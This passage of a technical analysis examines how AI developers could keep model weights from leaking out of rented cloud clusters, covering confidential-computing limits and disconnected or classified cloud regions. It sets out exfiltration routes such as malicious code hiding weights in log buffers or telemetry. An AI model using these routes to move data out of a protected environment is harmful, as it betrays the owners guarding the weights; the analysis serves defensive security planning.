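Thiergart and colleagues conclude that current AI chips fall short of the requirements in their draft SL5 Standard, partly because NVIDIA Blackwell relies on the host processor's protected environment, such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, to isolate memory and verify code. If an attacker breaks that environment, the GPU's protections can no longer be relied on.

They would prefer an AI chip that protects itself even when the whole host is hostile. Weights would arrive encrypted from their origin, and the chip would cut off the host's access to chip memory before decrypting them. It would encrypt any output before restoring access. An interposer on the host's memory would then capture no readable weights. A sufficiently skilled attacker could still open the chip, so they also call for tamper protection.

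Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for AI chips, removes the host processor from the trusted computing base. The chip controls its own memory, and its firmware checks the order of the tasks it receives because a hostile host might combine harmless operations into a harmful sequence. For example, an operation that copies data and another that exports results may each be legitimate, but together they could send out the weights. A developer could also merge many operations into one larger program and verify it as a whole, which would not require the chip maker's help.

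Ascend-CC is a research design, so a tenant can't simply choose it in place of Blackwell. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new security features take years to reach hardware and that developers have to involve chip makers early.

### Unreadable to the provider, but still leaving

Confidential computing controls who can read the memory and the traffic, but it leaves connections open in both directions, so even a flawless implementation would not create a one-way boundary.

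An attacker could hide malicious code in a library that the tenant has approved. The code would run inside the confidential virtual machine, where the weights are readable. It could encrypt them with the attacker's key and send them over the network, or copy them unencrypted into the memory that the virtual machine shares with the host. At 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, eight GPUs could transfer a terabyte of weights in about 13 seconds. The hardware would be working as designed, because it protects a program from the host but cannot detect malicious code within the program.

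Attestation narrows this risk by letting the tenant refuse keys to software it hasn't approved. But the fingerprint describes only what the processor loaded at startup, so it stays the same if an intruder later takes over an approved program through a bug.

Encryption makes the provider's network controls more useful. On an ordinary cloud server, a tenant has to trust the provider both to block outsiders and not to read the weights itself. With encryption, a provider that captures the traffic still has to decrypt it, and an outsider who corrupts the workload still has to get past the provider's firewall. Neither protection stops the provider's staff and the malicious code from working together to steal the weights.

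Confidential mode also reduces outgoing telemetry by disabling the performance counters and limiting what the BMC can read. The remaining health readings still leave the server and can carry a signal.

### Signatures and recorded traffic

Confidential computing depends on cryptography at almost every step. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

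A tenant can't tell from this whether its own servers are affected. NVIDIA's design uses AES-GCM to encrypt data, Diffie-Hellman to agree on keys, and digital signatures to identify firmware and chips, so the consequences of a weakness would depend on which of the three it affected.

Anyone who could forge the signatures could make a false attestation report or pass off malicious firmware as genuine. Systems would be at risk from then until their owners replaced the signature method. Replacement may be slow because manufacturers build some of the keys and signature-checking code permanently into the chips.

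A weakness in key agreement would also expose past transfers. The provider, or anyone else with access to the network, could store a copy of the tenant's encrypted traffic today and read the weights if they later worked out the key. Changing algorithms in the meantime would not protect the recorded copy. A terabyte of ciphertext fits on one ordinary disk, so keeping it for years costs almost nothing. A tenant could protect new transfers by adopting the newer standards early, or by carrying a random key to the site by hand, which would avoid key agreement but still depend on the encryption algorithm.

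## Dedicated hardware with the provider's link cut

Confidential computing leaves the provider's connection to the servers in place. A tenant with dedicated machines could cut that connection instead. Providers have already documented much of what stops working without it, because customers who keep cloud hardware in a factory or on an oil rig sometimes lose their connection by accident.

These documents can help show whether a job itself requires a link to the provider. If a function stops when the link drops, but the provider also sells a version that does the same job offline, the dependence comes from the product's design and not from the job. The comparison is imperfect because the documents describe intended behaviour, and most of the offline products are far smaller than a training cluster.

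### A link that opens only outward

AWS's *Thinking in terms of failure modes* explains that AWS Outposts puts AWS's own racks in a customer's building but keeps the control plane in an AWS Region, one of the groups of data centres that make up the public cloud. A connection called the service link joins the racks to the Region.

Only the Outpost opens this connection. According to AWS's *Firewalls and the service link*, the customer's firewall can therefore refuse every connection that starts outside, as long as it lets replies through. Once the link is open, it carries management traffic in both directions, along with traffic between the Outpost and the customer's networks in the Region.

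This reverses the rule for Nitro servers in AWS's own data centres, which only reply when the control plane contacts them. In either arrangement, information moves both ways. A data diode in either direction would break the service link, which must send and receive messages to set up its encrypted tunnel.

When the link drops, the servers keep working but the customer loses most of its control over them:

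| Function | With the service link down |
|---|---|
| Running virtual machines and their disks | Continue |
| Access from the customer's local network | Continues |
| Starting, stopping or terminating virtual machines | Fails or becomes unreliable |
| Moving work automatically from a failed server to a spare | Stops |
| Restarting after a power cut | Works only for machines that start from the server's own disks |
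| Metrics and logs | Stay on site for up to seven days, then may be lost |

AWS calls a system's ability to keep running without its control plane "static stability". The restart after a power cut is one example, and AWS added it in November 2024, according to *Announcing static stability for Amazon EC2 instances backed by EC2 instance store*. It doesn't cover virtual machines that start from EBS, AWS's network disks.

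Static stability would let a training run continue through a short disconnection. A long disconnection is harder to handle because servers keep failing. If each server fails once every three years on average, a cluster of 10,000 loses about nine a day, or roughly 820 over a 90-day run. AWS advises Outposts customers to order spare capacity for failures, but a customer who can't start new virtual machines offline would need the spares to be running already. The customer in this example would have to pay for about 8% more servers.

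AWS also handles repairs on Outposts. It monitors the racks over the link, and its staff can visit as soon as two business days after arranging a date with the customer. AWS's *Outposts rack maintenance* explains that staff replace whole servers or switches and don't diagnose faults on site. Before removing a server, they destroy a physical security key, which makes any data left on the machine unreadable. A replaced network device may still hold addresses and routing settings.

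This repair procedure would suit a tenant that needs to protect its model weights. A technician can swap a part without seeing the data on it, and the tenant's own staff could watch the key being destroyed. But AWS diagnoses faults from readings sent over the link, so a tenant without the link would have to find the faulty server itself and tell AWS which one to replace.

### What Google's software loses, and how soon

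Google Distributed Cloud comes in several forms. The software-only version runs on the customer's own servers and groups them into clusters with Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing applications across many machines. Google designs it for a permanent connection and tells customers not to plan on running it offline. It still publishes how long each function lasts without the connection:

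| Function | Documented tolerance |
|---|---|
| Creating or upgrading a cluster | None |
| Adding a server | None |
| Removing a server or deleting a cluster | Unlimited |
| Deploying applications with local tools | Unlimited |
| Sign-in and encryption keys held in Google Cloud | None |
| Certificates from Google's service for securing traffic between applications | 24 hours |
| Logs bound for Google | 4.5 hours, or 4 GiB per server |
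| System metrics bound for Google | 24 hours, or 6 GiB per server |
| Usage records for billing | Unlimited, stored until reconnection |

Operators can remove servers from an offline cluster but can't add new ones, because a new server has to fetch software from Google's registry and pass a check that only confirms the cluster can reach Google Cloud. The server does need the software, but a copy on a local disk would be enough.

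Google suggests a local replacement for most of the other functions that fail. Customers can keep logs and metrics on site, sign in through their own identity provider, store keys in their own hardware and issue certificates inside the cluster. A customer who sets this up in advance loses little when the link goes down, apart from the ability to expand or upgrade.

The certificate limit differs from the others because the computation itself doesn't change when a certificate expires. Applications use certificates to prove their identity to each other, and the link is needed only to renew those certificates. Microsoft's Azure Local, which also puts cloud software on a customer's site, has a similar but longer limit in its usual connected form. Microsoft recommends that its Kubernetes clusters contact Azure at least every 30 days. Otherwise the certificates may expire, and the customer may have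 to delete and rebuild the cluster. A tenant who disconnected such a cluster for a 90-day training run could lose it after about 30 days.

### What happens on reconnection

Data waiting to leave the cluster survives a temporary cut in the link. Google's software stores logs on each server's disk and sends them when the connection returns. A malicious program could write pieces of the weights into those logs while the cluster was offline, and the logging system would send them out later. With 4 GiB of log buffer per server, about 233 servers could hold a terabyte. An Outpost's seven-day store poses the same problem.

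The provider also regains its authority when the connection is restored. If a customer changed certain settings locally during an outage, Google's software overwrites those changes with the settings held in Google Cloud.

A tenant that plans to disconnect only during training therefore has to move the weights out before reconnecting, then wipe the buffers and every other place where a program could have left data. Connecting to the provider while the cluster is being built is less risky than reconnecting after training, because the cluster doesn't yet hold any weights that could leak.

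### Google's air-gapped cloud

Google also sells Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, a version for sites that never connect to Google. It includes the hardware, a local control plane and the tools to run them, and Google describes it as built for a "persistent disconnected mode". It supports offline operations that the software-only version doesn't, including creating and upgrading clusters. The software-only version's dependence on a live link for those tasks is therefore a design choice by Google.

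Customers can choose Google, another company they trust, or themselves as the infrastructure operator, Google's term for the highest-level administrator. Google (2025) states that only the platform administrator, a separate role on the customer's side, can grant access to customer data. The operator still manages the hardware and system software that enforce this division. A tenant that wanted to keep Google out would therefore have to fill the operator's role itself, which takes a staff able to run a cloud.

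According to Google, someone brings in software by downloading it on a connected computer, copying it to a portable drive, carrying the drive to the isolated site and comparing the files with a published checksum, a short fingerprint calculated from their contents. Google allows SHA-256 or the older MD5. Researchers have long known how to make two different files with the same MD5 checksum, so a cautious customer would use SHA-256. Either method detects damage in transit, but an attacker who can replace the files on the download site may be able to replace the checksum too. A digital signature checked with a key already at the isolated site would protect against that.

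The design keeps a management path that ends inside the customer's boundary. A separate physical network connects to the management side of every server. A 100-gigabit-per-second line also runs from the main installation to a rack of operations equipment, and on to the facility where the operators work. A terabyte could cross that line in 80 seconds. The air gap therefore has to enclose the operations facility as well as the servers, and the operators become part of the trusted computing base. Google itself warns that air-gapped sites remain exposed to insiders and supply-chain tampering.

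According to Google's overview, its usual API for support requests might not be available, and customers are referred to their account managers. Without an outgoing connection, a Google engineer elsewhere can learn only what someone chooses to bring out or describe by phone. If Google operates the hardware, its engineers can see much more because they work inside the boundary.

The system scales from three racks to hundreds, which is large for an isolated site, and NVIDIA A100 and H100 GPUs are listed as options. If each rack held four servers with eight GPUs each, 300 racks would hold 9,600 GPUs, though some racks would be needed for storage and networking. A cluster of 10,000 such servers would have 80,000 GPUs.

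Network speed may be the tighter limit. Google gives each rack an uplink of up to 1.6 terabits per second. Each GPU in a large cluster commonly gets 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second, so the uplink could carry the full traffic of only four GPUs. Google could build a separate network for GPUs at a site meant for training, but the standard racks look better suited to running models than to training a very large one.

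### Azure Local without Azure

Azure Local's control plane usually runs in an Azure region. In February 2026, Microsoft made an alternative called disconnected operations generally available. It runs the control plane on site in a virtual machine, according to *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* by Phillips, who heads Microsoft's specialised clouds. The customer gets a local copy of the Azure portal and local services for permissions, policies and keys.

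Microsoft does not operate the site. The customer buys servers from an approved list and runs them with its own staff or a partner's. Microsoft says the customer must set aside at least three of those servers for the control plane, each with 24 processor cores and 96 gigabytes of memory, which is a small share of a large cluster. A customer who controls the building and owns the machines is no longer renting them, and has most of the physical control that a cloud tenant lacks.

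To install Azure Local with disconnected operations, the customer registers it in the public Azure portal, downloads more than 250 gigabytes of files and carries them to the site. Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local* describes two modes. In the "air-gapped" mode, nothing connects to Azure. In the "limited connectivity" mode, the virtual machine that holds the control plane may connect to Azure to simplify updates and support, while traffic from the other servers stays on the customer's network.

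The limited mode is convenient but a poor choice for protecting weights. It disconnects the worker machines but leaves a link to the local control plane, which controls them all. An intruder who came in over that link would have the control plane's powers and could use them to open further paths.

Even in the air-gapped mode, data moves in both directions. Microsoft tells customers that they will always need to carry data in and out when required, such as updates going in and support logs coming out. It provides one way to collect logs on demand and a fallback for when the usual method fails.

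Log bundles are hard to inspect because they hold large amounts of text that only Microsoft's engineers may understand. Capping each bundle at one gigabyte would force a thief to use 1,000 of them to send out a terabyte, though an encryption key would still fit easily in one. The tenant can also refuse to send any logs and accept slower repairs. However, it can't easily leave the software unchanged for long, because customers must update frequently to keep Microsoft's support, according to the independent analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025).

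Microsoft has since made it easier to disconnect an existing site. In November 2026 it released a preview of a way to move management from Azure to a local control plane without interrupting running work (Microsoft, 2026). A customer could set up and test a cluster with Azure's help, disconnect it and only then bring in the weights. The software installed while the cluster was connected would still need checking, since any malicious code in it would remain after the link was cut.

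### The dispute over Azure Local's size

Computer Weekly's *Azure Local Disconnected looks the part for sovereignty. It isn't* attacked the product a month after its release. The article is polemical, but it draws its technical complaints from Microsoft's own documentation:

- Customers had to show a business need and wait up to ten business days for Microsoft's approval.
- Microsoft's Kubernetes service did not work in fully air-gapped installations.
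- An installation could have at most 16 servers, and its control plane became unstable beyond 20 workload clusters.
- A larger multi-rack version was still in preview and needed a permanent connection to Microsoft.

If all this was right, a customer could have a large installation or a disconnected one, but not both.

In April 2026, Microsoft announced that Azure Local could now support thousands of servers "within a single sovereign environment" (Microsoft, 2026). It noted in the same post that the platform runs connected, intermittently connected or fully disconnected. A Microsoft employee explained in a more technical post, *Azure Local expands to sovereign-scale infrastructure with disaggregated deployments* (troettinger, 2026), that the new design keeps data on separate storage machines instead of spreading it across the servers, which lets a cluster grow past 16 machines.

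Neither post states that an installation of thousands of servers can run disconnected, and the figures published since then are smaller. In *Azure Local Multi-Rack Deployments*, Maurer (2026) gives a limit of 64 machines for the new design and hundreds for the multi-rack version, and lists disconnected installations as a separate type without giving a size. Maurer also describes administrators restarting and reinstalling multi-rack servers directly from Azure, which suggests that this version still relied on the link in June. The thousands of servers may be a total across many smaller installations under one owner.

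The restrictions on access have lasted longer. In July 2026, customers still had to justify to Microsoft why they needed the product. Gaynor (2026), in *Disconnected Operations for Azure Local*, called the requirements burdensome and recommended the product only to organisations already committed to Azure Local. For a weight owner, the approval matters mainly at the start, because refusing a sale gives Microsoft no way into a site that is already running.

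Microsoft still described the disconnected Kubernetes service as a preview after the product's general release. In its November announcement, Microsoft said that Kubernetes clusters stay in place when a site moves to a local control plane, so it has probably fixed at least part of the problem. It has also answered the complaint about 16 servers, at least for connected sites. It remains unclear whether a large site can run without a link.

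None of this brings the product near the scale of frontier training. InfoQ's *Microsoft Makes Foundry Local and GitHub Enterprise Local Generally Available* (2026) noted that in November Microsoft announced support for NVIDIA's HGX B300 servers, which have eight GPUs each, but gave no date for it. Sixty-four of these servers would have 512 GPUs. Microsoft presents them as a way to run large models and agents locally, which is realistic at this size.

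### Oracle's isolated regions

Oracle sells complete, isolated cloud regions that have their own control planes and no connection to the internet. Staff with security clearances run them for governments and other customers with secret work. Singapore's defence technology agency chose one in 2025.

A whole region is in some ways easier to isolate than a rack, because an Outpost depends on services in its parent Region, while an isolated Oracle region contains its own. The isolated region still needs new software from Oracle, and its operators may need Oracle's help with faults they can't diagnose, so files have to cross the boundary on physical media or through a cross-domain solution. Oracle builds very large GPU clusters in its public cloud, but that doesn't show that it could run one of the same size in isolation.

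### Paying without a meter

The products that can go offline replace live usage reports in two ways.

In Google's software-only version, a program in the cluster records how many virtual processors the customer has, stores the records during an outage and reports them later. Google sets no technical limit on the delay, although its terms require the data eventually. It gives a tolerance of only 12 hours for renewing the licence. After that, components record errors and the customer can no longer upgrade, but work that is already running continues.

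Microsoft doesn't meter usage on disconnected Azure Local. The customer declares how many processor cores it plans to use and pays for them monthly on an annual term. The billing record is stored in a public Azure region, and Microsoft states that it contains no metadata from the site. Because the customer enters the core count on a web page before the server is installed, a compromised server can't use that number to send a message. This is close to Lampson's remedy for leaks through the bill.

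The fixed fee requires Microsoft to trust the customer's count. Directions on Microsoft suggests this may be one reason Microsoft restricts the product, since a connection makes it easier to bill customers for every machine they run. Microsoft hasn't explained the restriction, and the product's complexity could also be the reason. Either way, the conflict is commercial and a contract can settle it, for example by letting an inspector count the servers once a year, which wouldn't require any data to leave them.

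A developer training a frontier model could easily accept a fixed fee, because it rents whole clusters for long periods and uses them almost constantly. Metering mostly benefits customers whose needs vary.

### AWS AI Factories

AWS launched AI Factories in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *AWS and Anthropic Offer On-Site Claude to Enterprise Customers* (2026), the customer provides the building space and electricity, and AWS installs and manages servers with Trainium chips or NVIDIA GPUs. Each factory serves one customer, and AWS likened the arrangement to a private AWS Region. At the launch, AWS described a planned site for the Saudi company HUMAIN with up to 150,000 AI chips, far more than a disconnected Azure Local installation could hold.

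Of the products on the market, an AI Factory looks closest to a frontier-scale cluster that a customer could seal off. But dedicated hardware on a customer's premises can still depend on a link to the provider. An Outpost, for example, needs its link to AWS for almost every management task.

AWS does not appear to have documented the management link for AI Factories as fully as it has for Outposts. The comparison with a private Region suggests that the control plane may run on site. AWS is responsible for operating the machines, which suggests that it keeps some access to them. That access could be through staff in the building, a remote connection or both. AWS also runs isolated regions for classified government work, so it has the skills to build an AI Factory with no outside link, but this does not show that it offers one to ordinary commercial customers.

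AWS's promises about these sites mostly concern the customer's data. On 1 December 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that customers could use Claude models in their own buildings through AI Factories. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) presents this as a way for regulated industries to keep sensitive work under their control. OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way through Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) describes the aim as helping organisations that face limits on processing sensitive information elsewhere.

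Like the Nitro promise about customer content, these promises allow AWS to collect health readings and usage records. That may satisfy a bank that cares only about where its documents go, but not a developer trying to keep model weights from leaving.

A tenant negotiating for an AI Factory could ask AWS for a table like Google's, showing how long each function works offline. It would also need to know who can update the Nitro firmware on site. During acceptance trials, before any weights arrive, the tenant could unplug the outside line for a month to see whether AWS can still replace failed servers and start new jobs. This test would not reveal a hidden second path, so the tenant would still have to inspect the cables.

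These sites raise a different concern for Anthropic and OpenAI, because AWS has to put a model's weights on machines in the customer's building to run it there. The weight owner then depends on AWS to run the servers properly and on the customer to keep strangers away from them. A dishonest customer would have the physical access that attacks such as TEE.fail require. The owner of a deployed model may therefore want to keep the live link to AWS that a training tenant wants to cut, since AWS might notice if someone opened a server or took one offline.

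### The products compared

Frontier-scale here means roughly 10,000 servers working on one model.

| Product | Where the control plane runs | Who operates it | Outbound flows required | Suitability for frontier-scale training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Outposts | An AWS Region | AWS | Live management traffic, metrics and logs | Poor; starting and replacing machines needs the link |
| Google Distributed Cloud software-only | On site for daily work; Google Cloud for creating and upgrading clusters | The customer | Licence and usage traffic; live contact to add servers | Poor; an offline cluster can't grow |
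| Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped | On site | Google, a partner or the customer | None over a network to Google; support files by hand if the customer agrees | Possible for smaller runs; the standard rack network looks too slow for the largest |
| Azure Local disconnected operations, air-gapped mode | On site, in a virtual machine | The customer or a partner | None over a network; support logs by hand when needed | Poor; large disconnected sites remain unproven |
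| Oracle isolated regions | Inside the region | Staff with security clearances | None over the internet; support files by controlled transfer when needed | Plausible design, but unproven at this size |
| AWS AI Factories | Unclear; possibly on site | AWS | Unclear | Large enough; isolation from AWS not established |

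## Classified government cloud regions

For more than a decade, hyperscalers have run clouds cut off from their public ones, mostly for governments. A classified region is an isolated cloud region built for secret or top secret work. It has its own control plane and runs much the same software as a public region, so it is a large-scale test of whether a provider's cloud can work without the rest of the provider's network.

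### From one CIA contract to a market

In 2013 AWS signed a contract with the CIA, reportedly worth $600 million, to supply cloud services to all the US intelligence agencies. The first Top Secret region opened a year later. Rama's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* describes it as essentially a copy of AWS's public cloud on highly secured premises, for those agencies alone. AWS's *Amazon to launch second Secret Cloud Region in 2025* describes it as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work.

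AWS opened a Secret region in 2017 and let agencies outside the intelligence community use it if they had the right clearances. It announced a second Top Secret region in 2021 and opened a second Secret region in October 2025.

Rama mentions that days before AWS announced the 2017 region, a report emerged that the Defense Department had left nearly ten years of internet surveillance data in an unsecured S3 bucket. In an isolated region, the same mistake would have exposed the files only to people who could already reach the classified network.

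Microsoft, Google and Oracle followed Amazon in selling isolated clouds for classified work. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes Azure Government Secret, which has three regions more than 500 miles apart. Microsoft opened a Top Secret version of Azure in 2021. In 2022 the Defense Department chose all four companies for a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

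Defence contractors generally had to build their own computer rooms for classified programmes. That began to change in mid-2026, when AWS opened its Secret region to contractors' own work. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman was the first to use it this way, and that AWS expects to cut the time to set up a classified system from months to days.

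### What Impact Level 6 requires

The Defense Department publishes its rules for Secret clouds, which makes those clouds easier for outsiders to study than Top Secret ones. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the US military's networks, groups cloud services into four Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. The current rules are in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

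| Impact Level | Information | Who may share the infrastructure | Provider staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified, no special controls | Any customer | Any nationality |
| 4 | Unclassified but controlled | Other customers, behind strong virtual separation | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors working for them | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons" |
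| 6 | Classified up to Secret | Federal agencies and contractors doing Secret work for them | US citizens with a clearance |

At Level 6, the provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to government work. DISA counts the systems and networks that manage the servers as part of that infrastructure, so a provider can't run dedicated servers from its public control plane. Processing, storage and management must all be inside a "closed self-contained environment", in a building approved for classified information.

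Users reach the region over SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information, or over other approved circuits. An older edition of the rules, which Microsoft still quotes, allowed the closed environment to connect only to SIPRNet. DISA has since dropped that wording from the passage, but it still expects customers to send all their management and monitoring traffic over SIPRNet.

Outside government property, SIPRNet's connection to a provider's data centre can run over a commercial carrier's lines, protected by encryption. DISA also provides for travelling officials to connect over the internet through approved gateways, again with encryption. A Secret region is therefore air-gapped only in the loose sense, not by the strict definition. Its separation from the internet depends partly on cryptography, so a weakness like those Anthropic and OpenAI have announced could matter here if it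 affected the algorithms in use.

### Administrators inside the boundary

The provider's management connection is also two-way. If the provider's administrators work in a different building from the servers, DISA requires them to use separate management systems dedicated to Secret work. When the servers are on military property, the link between those systems and the servers must be an extension of SIPRNet or an approved encrypted tunnel. An administrator can send a command and read the reply, much as in a public region, but the administrator's workstation is also inside the classified environment.

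Provider staff log in with a hardware token for the Secret network. They must be US citizens with at least a Secret clearance, and they need a deeper background investigation if their work could affect the whole government. A provider may also give junior administrators temporary access for a single task if their supervisor has passed the deeper investigation. Cleaners and repair workers need a clearance-level check or an escort. The company also needs a facility clearance, and the clearance process covers its top management.

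DISA treats even cleared staff as a possible risk, noting that a provider's employees usually have no permission to see customer data but could gain access to it through their duties. It therefore requires that customers be able to encrypt stored data with keys that only the Defense Department controls, which makes theft harder for the provider's staff as well as for outsiders.

If someone puts classified files on a system that isn't approved for them, the customer can also delete the key to make every copy unreadable, without telling the provider that the files were there.

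Encrypting stored data doesn't protect it once it is in a server's memory, where a program needs to read it. DISA also accepts virtual separation between different agencies' Secret work, so the agencies may share servers. Inside the region, then, a government customer relies on much the same mechanisms as any other cloud tenant, and on the honesty of the people who operate them.

AWS's *DoD CC SRG* lists the services that DISA has authorised at each level. Those authorised in the Secret region include the identity, encryption-key, logging and name-lookup services. Customers there should therefore not have to contact the public cloud to sign in or look up an address, which is consistent with a self-contained control plane.

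The list also includes the software for AWS Outposts. An Outpost attached to the Secret region presumably still needs its two-way service link, but both ends would be inside the classified boundary.

### AWS Diode

AWS built a service called Diode to move data and software into classified regions. AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020) describes it as a cross-domain solution that runs entirely on AWS's infrastructure and delivers data from one cloud security domain to another. The sender stages the files in S3, then controls the transfer through an API. An organisation with its own data centre can also use Diode if it uploads its files to S3 first.

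In the 2020 description, Diode controls data flowing into AWS's classified regions, the direction a weight owner would want. AWS does not describe the hardware, so the name alone doesn't establish that Diode enforces this direction with a missing fibre, as Stevens's device does.

A sender normally wants to know whether a file arrived, but if Diode's API passes on a confirmation from the classified side, it has a return channel of the kind Kang and Moskowitz analysed, which could be enough to leak an encryption key. The API needs no return channel if it reports only that the file left the sending side.

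Approval applies to Diode as a whole system. Diode follows the intelligence agencies' process for managing security risk, which includes an approved security plan and a test by a joint government team against NIST's catalogue of security controls. AWS says this spares customers much of the work of getting their own transfer system approved. AWS does not explain what checks an individual file must pass or who can block it.

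In 2020, commercial companies could use Diode only to supply the US government with data or services, so a developer could not have bought it to protect its own training cluster. AWS now labels the paper as historical, so the restriction may have changed, but AWS has not publicly announced a change. AWS lists Diode as authorised at Impact Levels 4, 5 and 6, so the service is still in use for government work.

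Amazon opened the Secret region to contractors in 2026, but it limits the offer to cleared organisations doing classified work and did not mention Diode in its announcement. A contractor that sends files into the region for a defence programme would probably have met the 2020 condition anyway, so the opening is probably not a relaxation.

A policy change would not help an ordinary AI developer much, because Diode moves files into a region that is already isolated. It doesn't isolate a cluster in the public cloud, where the control plane would still have its own connection to every server.

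### The 2025 authorisation in Citadel

In June 2025, DISA announced that it could use an AWS cross-domain solution in Citadel, its environment for developing military software. The solution moves data between a "software factory" at Impact Level 5 and one at Level 6 (Mohseni, 2025, *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*). Developers had often carried files across by hand, for example by burning them to CDs.

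The announcement calls the service the AWS Cross-Domain Solution and doesn't mention Diode, so the two may or may not be the same product. It also doesn't specify which way data moves. Moving data "between" two systems could mean both ways, but the emphasis on transferring software suggests that most data goes from the unclassified side to the classified one.

Moving training data over a network link would be much faster than carrying it in on CDs. A training set of 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model learns from), stored at four bytes each, comes to 60 terabytes. That would fill about 86,000 CDs, but a link of one gigabit per second could carry it in under six days. If the link also carried data outward, a thief could use it to copy out a terabyte of model weights in 2.2 hours. Taking the same weights out on CDs would require more than 1,400 discs, which someone would probably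 notice.

Under its general policy, the Defense Department tries to limit the number of cross-domain links. A DoD (2015) instruction says its components should use an existing shared cross-domain service where one meets their needs, and build something new only if none does. An official must also authorise each system that contains a cross-domain link. Fewer links are easier to monitor, although each one then serves more people.

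### Software going in, bills and readings coming out

DISA expects a Level 6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one, so the provider has to keep bringing in software developed outside it. New services often arrive late. AWS launched DataSync, its file-copying service, in 2018 but announced it for the Secret region only in May 2025 (AWS, 2025). AgentCore, the AI agent service whose sandbox leaked name lookups, is authorised up to Level 5 but not at Level 6.

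DISA's citizenship rule covers people who can access the classified systems or the information on them. It doesn't obviously cover an engineer on the public side who writes code that the provider later installs in the region. DISA also leaves the software needed to operate or configure the cloud to separate approval processes. The provider's power to update, which weakens every promise about a Nitro server, therefore seems to remain inside a classified region.

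The region's outer boundary still makes a malicious update less useful to a thief, even when the provider's own software is at fault. On a public cloud server, the update could copy the weights and send them to an outside address. Inside the region, it would have to hide them in something that people or an approved system later take out.

Telemetry can stay in the region, where cleared staff can read it. AWS lists CloudWatch, CloudTrail and its health dashboard as authorised there. Under DISA's rules, the provider normally owns the logs it needs for billing, planning capacity, detecting attacks and checking the service's health, but owning them doesn't entitle it to take them out of the region. AWS would presumably like to combine hardware-failure figures from all its regions, but it has not published whether any leave the classified ones, or in what form.

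Billing gives the clearest hint that data leaves the classified side. AWS lists its tools for budgets, cost analysis and usage reports as authorised up to Level 5 and leaves the Level 6 column blank. But Amazon says contractors in the Secret region pay only for what they use, so something must measure that use and produce an invoice. Unless everyone who sends, checks and pays the invoice works on the classified side, at least a total has to cross to the unclassified side. An itemised bill for thousands of servers could reveal far more than a monthly total, which would reveal very little.

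Cleared US citizens staff and support AWS's Top Secret cloud around the clock. AWS describes the cloud as having "complete physical and network isolation." An uncleared specialist could help only with what a cleared colleague was allowed to describe. This slows work on rare faults, but it means that someone who understands the rules decides what information gets out.

People help protect classified systems, but they can also leak data from them. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst with a clearance, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from SIPRNet onto discs and gave them to WikiLeaks. The network's separation from the internet did not prevent the leak, because Manning had permission to read the files and could carry the discs out.

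By contrast, GovCloud, AWS's region for sensitive but unclassified government work, has ordinary network links to the public cloud. AWS explains how customers can use DataSync to copy files between storage in GovCloud and in a commercial region, managing the transfer from either side. The word "government" in a region's name is therefore a poor guide to whether data can leave it.

### AI models in classified regions

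Frontier models have already been deployed in these clouds. In 2024 Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies, where it could read files but not learn from them. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The company said agencies were already using the models and that only people working in classified environments had access.

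The cloud services needed to run models are now a standard part of the Secret region. AWS lists Bedrock and SageMaker as authorised at Impact Level 6, and customers can use SageMaker to train their own models. Since 2026 AWS has also advertised AI services in the region to cleared private organisations.

An outside thief would have to defeat the protections of a classified network to reach the weights of a model copy hosted in a classified region. But the owner's uncleared staff can't monitor how people use the model. The owner also relies on the government and the cloud provider to safeguard that copy, and has no boundary of its own against either of them.

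No developer has announced training a frontier model in a classified cloud region. A secret run would probably stay secret, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence that none has happened. These regions may soon have enough computing capacity for one. Washington Technology reports that AWS plans to spend up to $50 billion on 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity for the US government. If a GPU server draws 10 kilowatts, that is enough for 130,000 servers before allowing for cooling. A cluster of 10,000 servers would use about 8% of that capacity.

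The plan covers GovCloud and the Secret and Top Secret regions. AWS has not said how it will divide the capacity among them, or whether the machines will train models or mostly run them. A hundred megawatts spread over several sites would suit many agencies running models at once but would be awkward for a single training run.

Commercial developers would have another reason to avoid classified regions, because they would need to move the finished weights back out. Security staff generally treat a file from a classified system as classified until someone has reviewed it. Nobody can review a terabyte of weights the way they would read a document and confirm that it holds no secrets, particularly if the training software had access to any. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's warning about complex files fully applies, since the weights offer a huge number of places to hide data. A boundary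 strict enough to prevent theft of the weights might also prevent the developer from delivering them to customers.

This would matter less for a model that only the government will use, because an agency could train or adapt it on classified material and keep it in the same region. Classified regions look well suited to such work, which is very different from the usual case, where a company trains a model to sell access to it.

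### A boundary around the provider

Lampson's rule was that anything a confined program calls must be either confined or trusted. A classified region does both with the cloud provider. The government moves the provider's control plane, administrators and support desk inside the boundary, then investigates the staff to decide whether to trust them.

The boundary therefore surrounds both the provider and the tenant rather than separating them. AWS's control plane still manages AWS's servers, and AWS's staff still operate both. Success at keeping Secret files off the internet is good evidence that a hyperscaler can run a cloud without its public control plane, but poor evidence that a tenant can keep secrets from the hyperscaler, because the government has tried to do that only by encrypting stored data.

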